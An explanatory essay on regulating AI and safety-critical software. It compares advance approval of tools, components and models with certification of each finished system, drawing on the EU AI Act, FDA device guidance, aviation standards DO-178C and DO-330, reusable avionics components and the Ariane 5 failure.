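# Approving AI techniques in advance versus certifying each deployed system

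## What can be approved, and what an approval does

Regulators have two ways to decide whether a technical product is safe enough to use. They can examine something that many products share, such as a software tool, a component or a company's way of working, and let later products rely on the result. Or they can assess each finished product in the setting where people will use it. Aviation authorities and medical regulators have long done both, usually in combination. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines them in its own way.

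Advance approval means that a regulator makes a decision on a technique, tool, component, model or developer, and later products can rely on that decision. System certification means assessing one finished system for its stated purpose and operating conditions, whatever the sector calls it.

Foundation models make it harder to choose between approving techniques and certifying deployed systems. A developer trains one of these large models on broad data, and other companies then adapt it to many tasks. The EU's AI Act calls it a general-purpose AI model. Under the act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, it must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A company that makes a product containing the model may have had no part in building it.

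### One model in three products

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it, and three other companies build on it. The first makes a tool that drafts radiology reports for a doctor to correct and sign. The second makes an assistant that answers aircraft mechanics' questions from the maintenance manuals. The third runs a service that reads CVs and ranks the applicants for an employer. Each is an integrator, a company that builds a component or model into a finished system and is responsible for the result. (The AI Act's nearest term is "downstream provider".) MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on sale in the United States used generative AI in a regulated way, so the radiology tool is still some way from the American market.

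In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) put the question of what a regulator could approve near the start of any regulatory design. For medicines the answer is fairly easy, since the regulator approves a molecule, which stays the same from one patient to the next. For a language model there are at least five candidates, ranging roughly from general to specific.

The most general thing that could be approved is a training method. A regulator, or a standards body with a regulator's backing, could accept a way of training or testing models for anyone who follows it. The decision would then cover a company's current model, its successors and competing models made the same way. But it would apply to the method, and two companies that follow the same method with different data end up with different models.

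The regulator could next approve the developer. It would look at how the company tests its products and handles faults, and then ask less of each product it ships. The developer doesn't quite fit the scale, because many companies can use the same method and one company can use many methods.

A development tool is narrower. Engineers use it to build or check a product, and they usually don't ship it with the product. The radiology company, for example, might have a program that compares each draft report with the doctor's findings and flags omissions. A regulator could qualify that program, as aviation authorities do with tools for aircraft software. Qualifying a tool means finding that people can trust it for a stated task without fully rechecking its output.

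The model itself is a component that ships with the product, or at least runs behind it. In a passage that appears in AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring a government licence to deploy the most advanced models widely, and perhaps to develop them at all. But it is hard to say where one model stops and another begins. Carpenter and Ezell point out that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can change a model's behaviour, and so can the software that integrators wrap around it. If the CV company fine-tunes the approved model on ten years of hiring decisions, it may no longer have the approved model. Conversely, a new model with nearly the same design and data as an old one might not need a fresh review.

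The three finished products are at the specific end, and each has its own assessment. A regulator who works at this end repeats a good deal of work, because all three products use the same model.

The regulator's choice of what unit to approve also determines what it can learn from later experience. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of hip implants, where a regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients only because the devices, and what patients go through with them, are similar enough to compare. A fault report from the radiology tool may reveal something about the underlying language model, or it may concern only how one hospital's software feeds text to the model. In the second case, the report has no bearing on the systems in the hangar or the hiring office.

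### Why the same model can be safe in one product and unsafe in another

The harm a fault does depends on who is in a position to catch the error and what happens if they miss it. Suppose that in all three deployments, the model drops the word "not" or "no" once in every thousand documents. A radiology department that drafts 200 reports a day gets a faulty draft about every five days, and the radiologist, who has looked at the scan, has a fair chance of noticing that "no fracture" has become "fracture". The mechanic is less able to catch the error, since he asked the assistant because he didn't remember the manual. If "do not reuse the bolt" loses its "not", he may put the old bolt back in. The CV service produces about 50 bad summaries over 50,000 applications, and probably nobody rereads the applications it has ranked at the bottom.

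Other faults matter in only one product. If the model writes slightly warmer summaries for applicants with certain names, that is a serious problem in hiring but irrelevant to a maintenance manual.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reasons similarly in a discussion paper of August 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises it as saying that risk depends on what the software does, from offering information to acting on its own, and on the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Both depend on the product, and the company that trained the model controls neither, so the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, whatever is already known about the model. The discussion paper is a request for comment, and FDA's page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of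 Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it does not change policy.

Some dangers come from the model itself, whatever system it is used in. The AI Act calls these systemic risks. They stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread "at scale across the value chain". An integrator who inspects a CV-ranking service is unlikely to find out whether the model inside it could help someone attack a power grid. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by a technology industry association, comes close to arguing that regulators should leave models alone and look only at uses. He calls the act's separate category for general-purpose models inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach.

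Regulators who approve something in advance try to deal with the problem of use by attaching limits, and the limits have names:

- Intended use is what a manufacturer says its product is for, and it fixes what the regulator assesses. In the AI Act the term is "intended purpose", and the provider's sales materials count towards it along with the instructions and the technical documentation, so a careless brochure can widen the claim.
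- Context of use belongs to a qualified tool. It is the stated purpose, users, inputs and limits within which others may rely on it. A regulator might qualify the omission-checker for chest X-ray reports in English and for nothing else.
- Assumptions of use are conditions that must hold in the new system for earlier evidence to count. The model's developer may have tested it only on documents below a certain length, say, and the maintenance manuals may be longer.

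### Permission, presumption and credit

Approval of a technology can have at least three legal effects, and a product can have one without the others.

Most people think of approval as permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test its product before taking a further step, such as release, and the regulator uses the test data to decide whether to allow that step. For medical devices, the FDA asks for "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", with more rigorous testing and review for riskier devices, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). The radiology tool would need this kind of permission if it counts as a device. That permission would not cover the mechanic's assistant, even though both run on the same model.

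A presumption of compliance is weaker but applies more widely. Products get it by following a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard, once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. If the CV company follows such a standard, the authorities must presume that its service meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission's questions and answers (*Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*) explain that this moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, who have to show that the product falls short. *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems (those in sensitive uses such as hiring), but only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirement in question.

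The presumption doesn't replace the conformity assessment, the EU procedure in which the maker or an outside body shows before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. The presumption also depends on standards, which have come late. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, list the delay among the reasons compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The obligations for hiring systems now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

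Certification credit is a matter of bookkeeping. A regulator counts a requirement as met because of evidence that it, or another authority, has already accepted elsewhere. The clearest definitions are in the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on software that several aircraft systems share. The requirements there are the objectives of DO-178B, an industry document on how to develop and check airborne software. For each objective the component's developer claims one of three amounts:

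- Full credit means that the component's evidence meets the objective and the integrator has nothing further to do.
- Partial credit means that the integrator has to complete the work. This holds even if the developer has spelled out exactly what remains.
- No credit leaves the whole objective to the integrator.

If an assumption fails, for instance because the integrator uses a different compiler, the credit for that objective no longer applies. The mechanic's assistant would fall outside this scheme because it runs on a tablet in a hangar, not in the aircraft, but the same method of tracking assumptions and credit would suit it well.

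Credit alone does not allow anyone to sell anything. The FAA issues its letter accepting a component only after it has certified or authorised a product that contains it, so the advance approval starts with a system certification. Acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next.

Some filings have none of these effects. The FDA has raised the possibility of a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would submit confidential information for device makers to refer to in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any device use, and that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness.

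### Checking before sale and monitoring afterwards

Regulators also act after a product reaches its users. They collect reports of harm, order new warnings and take products off the market. Under the AI Act, the provider does part of this work through post-market monitoring, which means routinely collecting and reviewing experience with its systems to spot when something needs correcting.

A check before sale gives the regulator leverage, because the company can't earn anything until it has produced the evidence. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on an argument by the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Monitoring after sale produces better evidence, because it covers more real users than any trial can, but by then the regulator has lost most of its leverage. Carpenter and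 Ezell cite a study of the follow-up research that companies had to do on new drugs the FDA had approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed 26 of the 85 required studies.

That record matters for AI because the FDA is now asking whether it could accept more uncertainty about generative AI devices before sale in return for closer monitoring later. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) observes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

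Software can change after a regulator has reviewed it, which complicates approval. One solution is the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with a device. The plan lists future changes the maker may make without a new submission. The AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" similarly excludes changes that the provider foresaw and planned in the initial assessment.

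### The case for each approach

Advance approval avoids repeated work. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) explained that, under the FAA's then-new guidance on shared components, an integrator could take credit for the original developer's work "without necessarily having to see it". Advance approval also lets a company know before it starts building which parts the regulator has settled. Certifying each deployed system, by contrast, lets the regulator examine how the system is actually used, including by a tired radiologist or an employer who never looks below the top ten candidates.

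Approving the model and approving the product each miss problems that the other can catch. Someone who approves the model cannot know all the products it will end up in. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the integrator, which builds the model into a product, knows that product but often lacks the expertise, the money and above all the access to the developer's private information needed to test the model properly. The Carnegie Endowment reached a similar conclusion about AI laws in general. It compared the EU's single broad act, then still a draft, with China's narrower rules for particular applications, and found that neither kind of law is fully sufficient on its own.

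The regimes in the table divide the work in different places.

| Regime | What the regulator or assessor looks at | What the integrator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool qualification for aircraft software | A development tool, for a stated task | Use the tool only for that task, under the same conditions |
| Reusable aircraft software | An unchanged component, within stated limits | Meet the assumptions, finish the partial objectives, test the whole system |
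| Technical standards | A class of techniques or a way of working | Show that its own system follows the standard |
| Qualification of medical development tools | A tool, for one context of use | Stay within that context and supply the rest of the evidence |
| Approval of medical software developers (an FDA experiment) | A company's way of working | Answer for each product, with a lighter review |
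| FDA device review | A finished device, for its intended use | Answer for everything in the device, including a bought-in model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A finished system, for its intended purpose | Meet all the requirements, with help from standards where they exist |
| Predetermined change control plan | A list of future changes to one device | Keep to the list and test each change as the plan requires |
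| Foundation model master file (an FDA proposal) | Information about a model, with no approval of it | Demonstrate that the device is safe and effective |
| Approval of a foundation model before release | The model, before anyone builds on it | Assess each product for its own use |

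## Qualifying the tools that build and check aircraft software

Engineers use software tools to build and check aircraft software. One tool turns a design model into source code, another checks that the code follows the coding rules, and another runs the tests. A fault in any of them could leave an error in the aircraft, so a company has to show that it can rely on the tool. The rules for this are in DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, and its companion DO-330, which deals only with tools. Both came out in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts them as one way of meeting the airworthiness regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has closely matching guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

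How much a company has to check depends on what could happen if the software failed. A safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level: A if a failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if it would have no effect on safety. Higher levels have more objectives and require stricter evidence. At level D, according to FAA (2003) guidance on DO-178B, nobody has to verify the source code. The company only has to show that the finished program meets its requirements. At level A, engineers also check the source code against the detailed design, the architecture and the coding standard, among other things. The level depends on what the software does in a particular aircraft, so the same program can be level C in one aircraft and level A in another.

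### When a tool needs qualification

A tool needs qualification when a company uses it in place of work that DO-178C requires and nobody checks the result. The FAA put this as three questions, and the company must qualify the tool if the answer to all of them is yes:

- Can the tool put an error into the airborne software, or miss one that is already there?
- Will its output go without verification by some other activity?
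- Does the company use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required process?

Qualifying a tool has to give at least as much confidence as the work the tool replaces. A code generator doesn't need to be qualified if engineers review every line it writes, as they would review a colleague's code, but it does if they want to skip that review. One project may therefore have to qualify a tool that another project can use without qualifying it.

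Most tool faults pose no danger to an aircraft. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015), a paper by a consultant on airborne software, lists several harmless ones: the tool may crash and produce no file, the compiler may reject the code, or a comment or header may be wrong. The dangerous fault is code that compiles but doesn't match the design, and goes undetected at every later step.

### Three criteria and five qualification levels

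DO-178C sorts tools by the harm they could do and by what the company wants to stop doing because of them:

- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that it could insert an error. The usual example is a code generator.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates a check and could miss an error, where the company also uses the results to drop or reduce some other activity. A static analyser (a program that examines code without running it) falls here if the company cites its results as a reason to skip certain tests.
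- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could only miss an error, where the company claims nothing beyond the check itself.

Checking tools are easier to qualify than code generators because a checking tool can only miss a mistake somebody has already made, while a code generator can introduce an error by itself.

DO-178C introduced criterion 2. The document relies on several overlapping checks, and a company that uses an analyser to justify less testing removes one of them. Pothon (2013) points out in *DO-330/ED-215* that criteria 2 and 3 differ only in the credit the company claims, so the same analyser can fall under either.

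The criterion and the software level together determine one of five Tool Qualification Levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| What the tool could do | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, while its use excuses other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
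| Criterion 3: only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The effort needed to qualify a tool varies widely. Pothon compares the effort for a code generator to that of developing the airborne software itself. At TQL-4, the tool's developer still has to document every function and verify the tool against that documentation, while at TQL-5 the company using the tool can qualify it on its own, without data from the developer.

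### Who does what under DO-330

DO-330 divides the work between the tool's developer and its user, meaning the company or team that builds airborne software with it. For a commercial tool, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The user decides that the tool needs qualification, works out the level and states the credit it wants. It puts all this in its Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which it submits to the authority early in the project.
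2. The developer writes operational requirements, which describe what the tool should do for its users. The user adds whatever its own project needs, along with any limits on how its engineers will use the tool.
3. The developer designs, writes and tests the tool in its own test environment. Its detailed requirements have to cover every function, including those this particular user will never touch. They also have to identify the ways the tool can fail and define its response, so that it doesn't carry on and produce wrong output.
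4. The user installs the tool on the machines where its engineers will run it.
5. The user validates the tool there. It reviews the operational requirements to see whether they are complete enough for the credit claimed, and it runs the tool to see whether it meets the project's needs.
6. The user goes through the tool's known problems and works out whether any of them reduces the credit. This applies at every level, and it can be awkward at TQL-5, where the vendor may have supplied nothing.

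Step 3 shrinks or disappears at TQL-5. Throughout, both companies keep version records and do quality assurance for their own share of the work.

The tool's user answers to the certification authority. According to Pothon, this is because companies claim qualification separately for each system, and only the user knows the system. The FAA tells the company seeking certification to submit the main qualification documents and have the rest ready on request. A vendor can supply most of the evidence without making its own case to the authority.

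### A code generator and a rule checker at level A

Suppose a company writing level A flight control software wants to use two tools. One generates source code from the engineers' design models, and the other checks source code against the company's coding rules.

The generator falls under criterion 1 and needs TQL-1. Its requirements must define every rule for translating a model element into code. The developer then has to verify the rules and test that the tool follows them. In return, the company can claim credit for DO-178C's objectives on verifying source code. These require the code to match the detailed requirements and the architecture, be verifiable and traceable to the design, conform to the coding standard, and be accurate and consistent.

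Engineers still have to analyse the longest time the code could take to run and how much memory it uses, which they can only do once the code exists. They also have to confirm that they ran the generator on every input file, and to check the models, since even a correct generator will carry design errors into the code.

The company may also be able to claim credit for some of the testing. An appendix to DO-330 describes three scenarios, and in the one that gives the most credit, tests on a representative set of models replace tests of the code against its detailed requirements. The company runs these tests once, when it qualifies the tool, rather than for every version of the software. That saving is probably the main reason to take on TQL-1.

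The rule checker falls under criterion 3 and needs only TQL-5. It receives credit for only one objective, that the source code conforms to the coding standard, and only for the rules it checks. If the standard has 150 rules and the tool covers 120, engineers must check the code against the other 30. A clean result does not show that the code behaves correctly.

If the company later wants to use a checking tool's results to drop other checks on level A software, the tool falls under criterion 2 and must be qualified at TQL-4. Pothon describes a gradual way to get there. The company first qualifies the tool at TQL-5 and keeps records of its use. If the records show that another verification activity never finds an error, the company can use them to argue for TQL-4 and for dropping that activity. If it can't assemble the evidence for TQL-4, it can keep using the tool at TQL-5 with the smaller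 credit.

### A tool is qualified for one system at a time

Pothon writes that companies would like to use qualified tools without any further work, but they can't, because under DO-330 "a tool is qualified only for use on a specific system". That system is the one whose certification plan states the intention to use the tool.

The restriction makes sense because the required level depends on the software in that system, the credit depends on which work the project drops, and the validation depends on the user's own machines and settings. A generator that one company has qualified at TQL-3 for a level C display doesn't automatically meet TQL-1 for another company's level A flight controls.

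Companies can carry over the evidence, however. Much of what the developer produces is the same for every user, so a vendor can package it separately from the work each user must do. The FAA was already recommending something similar in 2003, when it noted that later projects could refer to a separate set of tool documents if they used the tool in exactly the same way.

The new project can reuse the evidence without rework only if it needs the same TQL or a lower one and the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are unchanged. If only the environment changes, say because the company buys new workstations, the user can assess the effect without the developer's help. A new version of the tool requires an analysis of what to verify again.

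A change in the rules can also reduce the value of old evidence. DO-178B had one category for all checking tools. An analyser that a company qualified under DO-178B still suffices where a project needs TQL-5. But if the project needs TQL-4, because the analyser now falls under criterion 2 on level A or B software, the FAA expects the company to requalify it under DO-330.

Advance approval of these tools is only partial, even though DO-330 is specifically about tools. The authority accepts one use of a tool while certifying a product, rather than approving the tool in isolation. Later projects can reuse the evidence, but they still have to complete it themselves.

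### What regulators have proposed for AI-based tools

In a discussion paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA said that AI-based tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs (EASA, 2026). If nobody does this and safety-related work depends on the output, EASA wants the company to qualify the tool, with stricter demands where the risk is greater. This is much the same test that the FAA described in 2003. EASA applies it to AI tools in approved organisations generally, and wants each part of aviation to have its own way of deciding which tools need qualification.

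Much depends on what counts as full verification. An engineer who skims 2,000 lines of plausible generated code hasn't fully verified them. EASA warns in the same paper that operators may trust AI systems too much, and that putting a human in the loop doesn't resolve the problem.

ISO/IEC 22440, an international standard on functional safety and AI systems, is also in preparation. Its draft has an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to workshop slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. For now, a company that wants credit for an AI tool in aircraft software has to follow DO-330.

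### Varying outputs and silent updates

Language models are a poor fit for DO-330. A conventional code generator receives credit because its developer can write down each translation rule and test it. Nobody can list such rules for a language model. EASA notes that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data, and that a model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and training. The evidence required from a tool's developer at TQL-1 to TQL-4 would therefore be hard to produce even if the model's developer shared everything.

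The outputs also vary. An engineer who asks a language model for the same function twice may get two different programs. DO-178B allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools, and the FAA thought many people read this too strictly. In its view a tool could count as deterministic if the company could show that every possible variation in its output was correct. Its example was a diagram editor that stores data in an order the user doesn't control. But it made an exception for tools that affect the final executable program in the aircraft, which had to give the same output for the same input. (The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) later updated this guidance to cover DO-178C as well.)

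A language model that writes flight code would have trouble satisfying either reading. A company might make the model repeatable by running a fixed copy with the randomness turned off. That wouldn't show that the output was correct, and a small change in the wording of a request could still produce a quite different program.

Updates are a separate problem, because many companies use language models over the internet, where the provider can replace the model without telling anyone. Under DO-330, the user has to identify and archive the version of the tool, and can reuse earlier evidence unchanged only if the version is the same. The user can't do this with a model that the provider hosts and changes on its own schedule. Keeping a fixed copy in-house would solve this part of the problem.

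*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a different approach from the nuclear field, where developers use AI coding agents on MOOSE, a simulation framework, under the nuclear quality assurance standard NQA-1. The developers give the agents narrowly defined tasks, and a person steps in if the results fall outside set criteria. They keep a readable log of the AI interactions, and an independent human reviewer verifies the software. Developers can use the records to reconstruct the process only approximately, with whatever versions of the AI tools are current. In DO-330's terms, that may be acceptable because the reviewer verifies the result, so nobody claims credit for the agent.

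A language model that only reviews code would, in principle, be easier to qualify. It would fall under criterion 3, and the company could seek TQL-5 without any data from the model's developer. But the company would still have to state which errors the model finds and show that it finds them, which is difficult when the model may flag a fault on one run and miss it on the next.

### Checking an unqualified tool with a qualified one

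The usual response to these difficulties is to leave the AI tool unqualified and qualify whatever checks its output. DO-330 already allows this for ordinary tools. In Pothon's example, a code generator for level A software would need TQL-1 on its own. If a separate tool verifies the generated code, the generator needs no qualification and the verifying tool needs only TQL-5.

The company gets less credit in exchange. It can claim credit for the objectives on verifying the source code, but it has to do all the testing that a TQL-1 generator might have let it skip. The checking tool also has to cover every objective that the company claims for it, and the two tools must not share a fault. Avoiding a shared fault may require separate development teams or different technical methods, and it rules out using the same software libraries in both tools. Pothon presents this as his own view. An industry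 forum couldn't agree on the subject, and authorities may give different answers.

Coverage is the hardest condition to meet. The approach has worked for generated configuration files and databases, where engineers can define in advance exactly what the output should contain. *Streamlined Airborne Software Development for Large UAVs* (2025) describes a conventional toolchain whose output is similarly predictable. It fills in templates from interface definitions to generate the code that passes data between a drone's systems. Its developers are working on automatic verification, and if that succeeds they plan to seek TQL-5 for use up to level C. They may have chosen that limit because above level C, a checking tool used to justify skipping other work needs more than TQL-5. For source code that implements a functional design, one checking tool is rarely enough, and companies usually combine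 several with manual review.

Language models make coverage harder still. A tool that checks an ordinary generator can compare each piece of code with the one translation the rules allow. A language model can write many different programs that satisfy the same request, so the checking tool has to determine what the code does.

*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) used a commercial static analyser to check C++ code from several models, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, for violations of MISRA C++, a set of coding rules. If a company qualified such an analyser at TQL-5, it could claim the objective on coding standards for AI-written code, just as for handwritten code, but it would still have to meet all the other objectives.

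In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write Java programs to control a ground robot, the safety system of an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. Their system, FORGE, extracted a mathematical model from each program and passed it to three verifiers that each check for different kinds of fault. When a verifier rejected the program, FORGE turned the failure into a correction request and the language model tried again.

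None of the 30 programs that Claude wrote in a single attempt passed all the checks. With feedback, all 15 runs ended with a program that passed, after two or three rounds. In another 15 runs, the researchers hid the verifiers' results and told Claude only whether its code compiled and whether FORGE could process it. All 15 ended with code that at least one verifier rejected. In six of these runs only the verifier Dafny caught the fault, and in two only Isabelle did, so leaving out either one would have let faulty code through.

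These numbers come from one language model and three fairly similar controllers, and a stronger model might well pass more often at the first attempt. The bigger limitation for certification is that most of the checking applies to models that FORGE extracts from the Java. If the extraction gets the code's meaning wrong, the proofs are about a different program. Wei and colleagues haven't qualified this tool chain and call doing so "substantial future work", so for now they offer the results as evidence for a human engineer to review. But the extraction software follows fixed rules that people can write down and test, so qualifying it looks more manageable than qualifying Claude.

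FORGE's verifiers also have an advantage over a second language model in the same role. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that static analysers and proof tools don't share a language model's assumptions about code, so their weakness is coverage, not a lack of independence. Another language model might have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, and the company would have to show that the two didn't share a fault. The paper adds that as tools take over more code checking, people are left to decide whether the specification is right. That is a substantial job. Wei and colleagues had to write 155 requirements for three small programs, the longest of which was 618 lines.

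## Accepting a software component for reuse in other aircraft

Unlike tools, which stay on the ground, an operating system or a communications library becomes part of the aircraft, and the same one may suit many kinds of onboard computer. According to the FAA's guidance on reusable components, a supplier that wanted to reuse such software in a second aircraft before 2004 had to either resubmit all its evidence and repeat the work, or trace the evidence back through the earlier approval and argue that it still held. An engineering manager at Rockwell Collins, which makes aircraft electronics, told Aviation Today in 2005 that taking approved software to a different FAA office could take more than half the effort of the first certification.

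The 2004 guidance, Advisory Circular 20-148, gave suppliers a way to reuse accepted evidence from one company's project in another's. It is voluntary, and the FAA's website still lists it as active.

### What the developer has to write down

The component's developer goes through every DO-178B objective that applies at its software level. For each one it records the credit it wants, its assumptions about how integrators will use the component, the evidence that the component complies, and the work left to the integrator. The FAA suggests setting this out as a table. For an operating system, three of the rows might look like this:

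| Objective | Credit sought | Assumption | Evidence | Left to the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code follows the coding standard | Full | Nobody alters the source code | Review records | Nothing |
| The finished program meets its detailed requirements | Partial | Same compiler and settings | Tests on the developer's own computer | Rerun the tests on the aircraft's computer |
| Requirements trace back to those of the aircraft system | None | None | None | All of it |

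The last row doesn't indicate poor work, because the developer doesn't know which aircraft will use the component. Without knowing that, the developer usually can't trace the component's requirements to the aircraft's requirements or judge how the component's design decisions affect the aircraft's safety.

The developer also has to analyse any behaviour that could cause problems for the systems around the component, such as late data. A short data sheet summarises the component's functions, limitations, assumptions, exact configuration and open problem reports. A developer that doesn't want to give a customer its source code can put the code in escrow, as long as the FAA can still inspect it.

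### The first aircraft comes before the letter

The developer, the integrator, the company applying for certification and the FAA first agree that the component is meant for reuse, and the plans for both the component and the system record this. The developer then builds and tests the component. The integrator puts it into a product and completes whatever the developer left unfinished. After the FAA certifies or authorises that product, it writes the developer an acceptance letter.

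The letter lists the documents the FAA accepted, with their revision numbers, along with the software level, target hardware, assumptions and known limitations. It also summarises the extra work the first integrator did.

The first component to get a letter was a small program that compresses speech for digital radios, accepted at level C. Aviation Today reported that a Rockwell Collins radio containing it gained certification on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737 in October 2004, and the letter followed in January.

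LynxOS-178 was a much larger project. It is an operating system, which divides a computer's time and memory among the programs running on it. Its maker, LynuxWorks, wanted acceptance at level A. Rockwell Collins had adapted an earlier LynuxWorks product for the cockpit displays of a business jet, the Bombardier Challenger 300, and then licensed its changes back to LynuxWorks. LynuxWorks could therefore work from Collins's certification records, but it still had to show that it could develop level A software by itself. The company told Aviation Today that one person could review about 20 lines of code a day, and that the core of such an operating system might have 100,000 to 200,000 lines. At that rate, a single reviewer would need more than twenty years.

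LynuxWorks hoped to finish by August 2005 and received its letter in 2006. A table from Lynx Software Technologies (2020), as the company is now called, lists separate acceptances for version 2.0 in 2006, version 2.2.2 in 2011 and version 2.2.4 in 2020. A letter doesn't cover a changed component, so each version needed its own.

The same document calls LynxOS-178 the only operating system with this kind of FAA acceptance. If so, few operating system vendors had used the procedure in sixteen years, and some of the reasons were already clear in 2005. Honeywell's certification manager for one of its cockpit systems told Aviation Today that the first applicant has to do extra work that may help a competitor. BAE Systems had considered the procedure for parts of a helicopter's flight controls and found it would cost more than the traditional route. Its director of software engineering said he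 might feel differently with four or five very similar applications. Green Hills Software, a rival of LynuxWorks, had already delivered certification packages for its own operating system 15 times without an acceptance letter.

### What the next integrator has to repeat

When another company wants to use an accepted component, the FAA can skip a second review of the component's data only if the component is unchanged, the new use stays within the letter's limits and nobody has identified a safety or performance concern. FAA staff on the new project read the letter, contact the office that handled the first acceptance and look at any problems reported in service.

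The integrator has more to do. It has to confirm that every assumption holds in its own system, complete the objectives with partial or no credit, and work out whether any open problem report matters for this aircraft. It also has to carry out a set of tests and analyses on the integrated system, whatever the developer has already done:

- Timing, memory and stack analysis shows whether the programs finish on time and fit into this computer's memory. (The stack is the working memory a program uses while it runs.)
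- Integration testing checks that the programs work together, and then that they work on the actual hardware.
- Coupling analysis traces how the component and the other programs depend on one another's data and control one another's execution.
- Robustness testing feeds the component unexpected or out-of-range inputs.
- Partitioning tests check the barriers that keep one program from disturbing another.
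- Bench, ground and flight tests cover the installation in the aircraft.

The developer can't supply the results in advance because they depend on the combination of component, computer and neighbouring programs. The integrator also has to identify functions that the first aircraft used and the new one doesn't, and make sure that nothing can activate them by accident.

The credit can still be substantial. According to LynuxWorks (2012), up to 65 per cent of an operating system's code can be independent of the hardware, and so suit this kind of acceptance. The remaining code, at least 35 per cent, falls outside it.

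### Letters for computers that run several functions

In many newer aircraft, one computer runs several functions that each used to have their own hardware, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. Under *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013), the FAA offers similar acceptance letters for the hardware modules and applications in these systems, but not for a complete system or its installation in an aircraft.

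The FAA may issue the letter before it certifies the aircraft if the component doesn't depend on the rest of the system, as with an operating system or a general-purpose computing module. The component still has to belong to a certification project, so a supplier can't get a letter for something that nobody has decided to install.

Under the FAA's modular avionics guidance, a processor from the same family does not automatically count as the same target hardware. An integrator that uses a different processor has to ensure that the software meets all the objectives on it, and document how it will show this. LynuxWorks, however, described its 2011 acceptance as applying to the whole PowerPC family.

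The FAA can cancel one of these letters, for instance if the component contributed to an accident or if its developer worked from incomplete requirements. New projects then can't reuse that version until the developer has dealt with the problem. Cancellation doesn't affect aircraft that already contain the component, so the FAA has to issue a separate order if those need fixing.

The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, an undated draft of replacement guidance, would base formal credit on authorisations that the agency gives to equipment meeting a published standard. The company installing the equipment would still have to show that the equipment suits the system.

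### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. FAA rules didn't apply to this European launcher, but the case is relevant because a reused software component caused the failure. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry's report, explains how software that had worked on Ariane 4 destroyed Ariane 5.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One part of it aligned the instruments before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it still ran for about 40 seconds of flight, so that the launch team could restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it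 so that the two rockets could share software.

The alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4's trajectory the value never came near that limit. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value exceeded the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off.

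The processor shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles fully to one side to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

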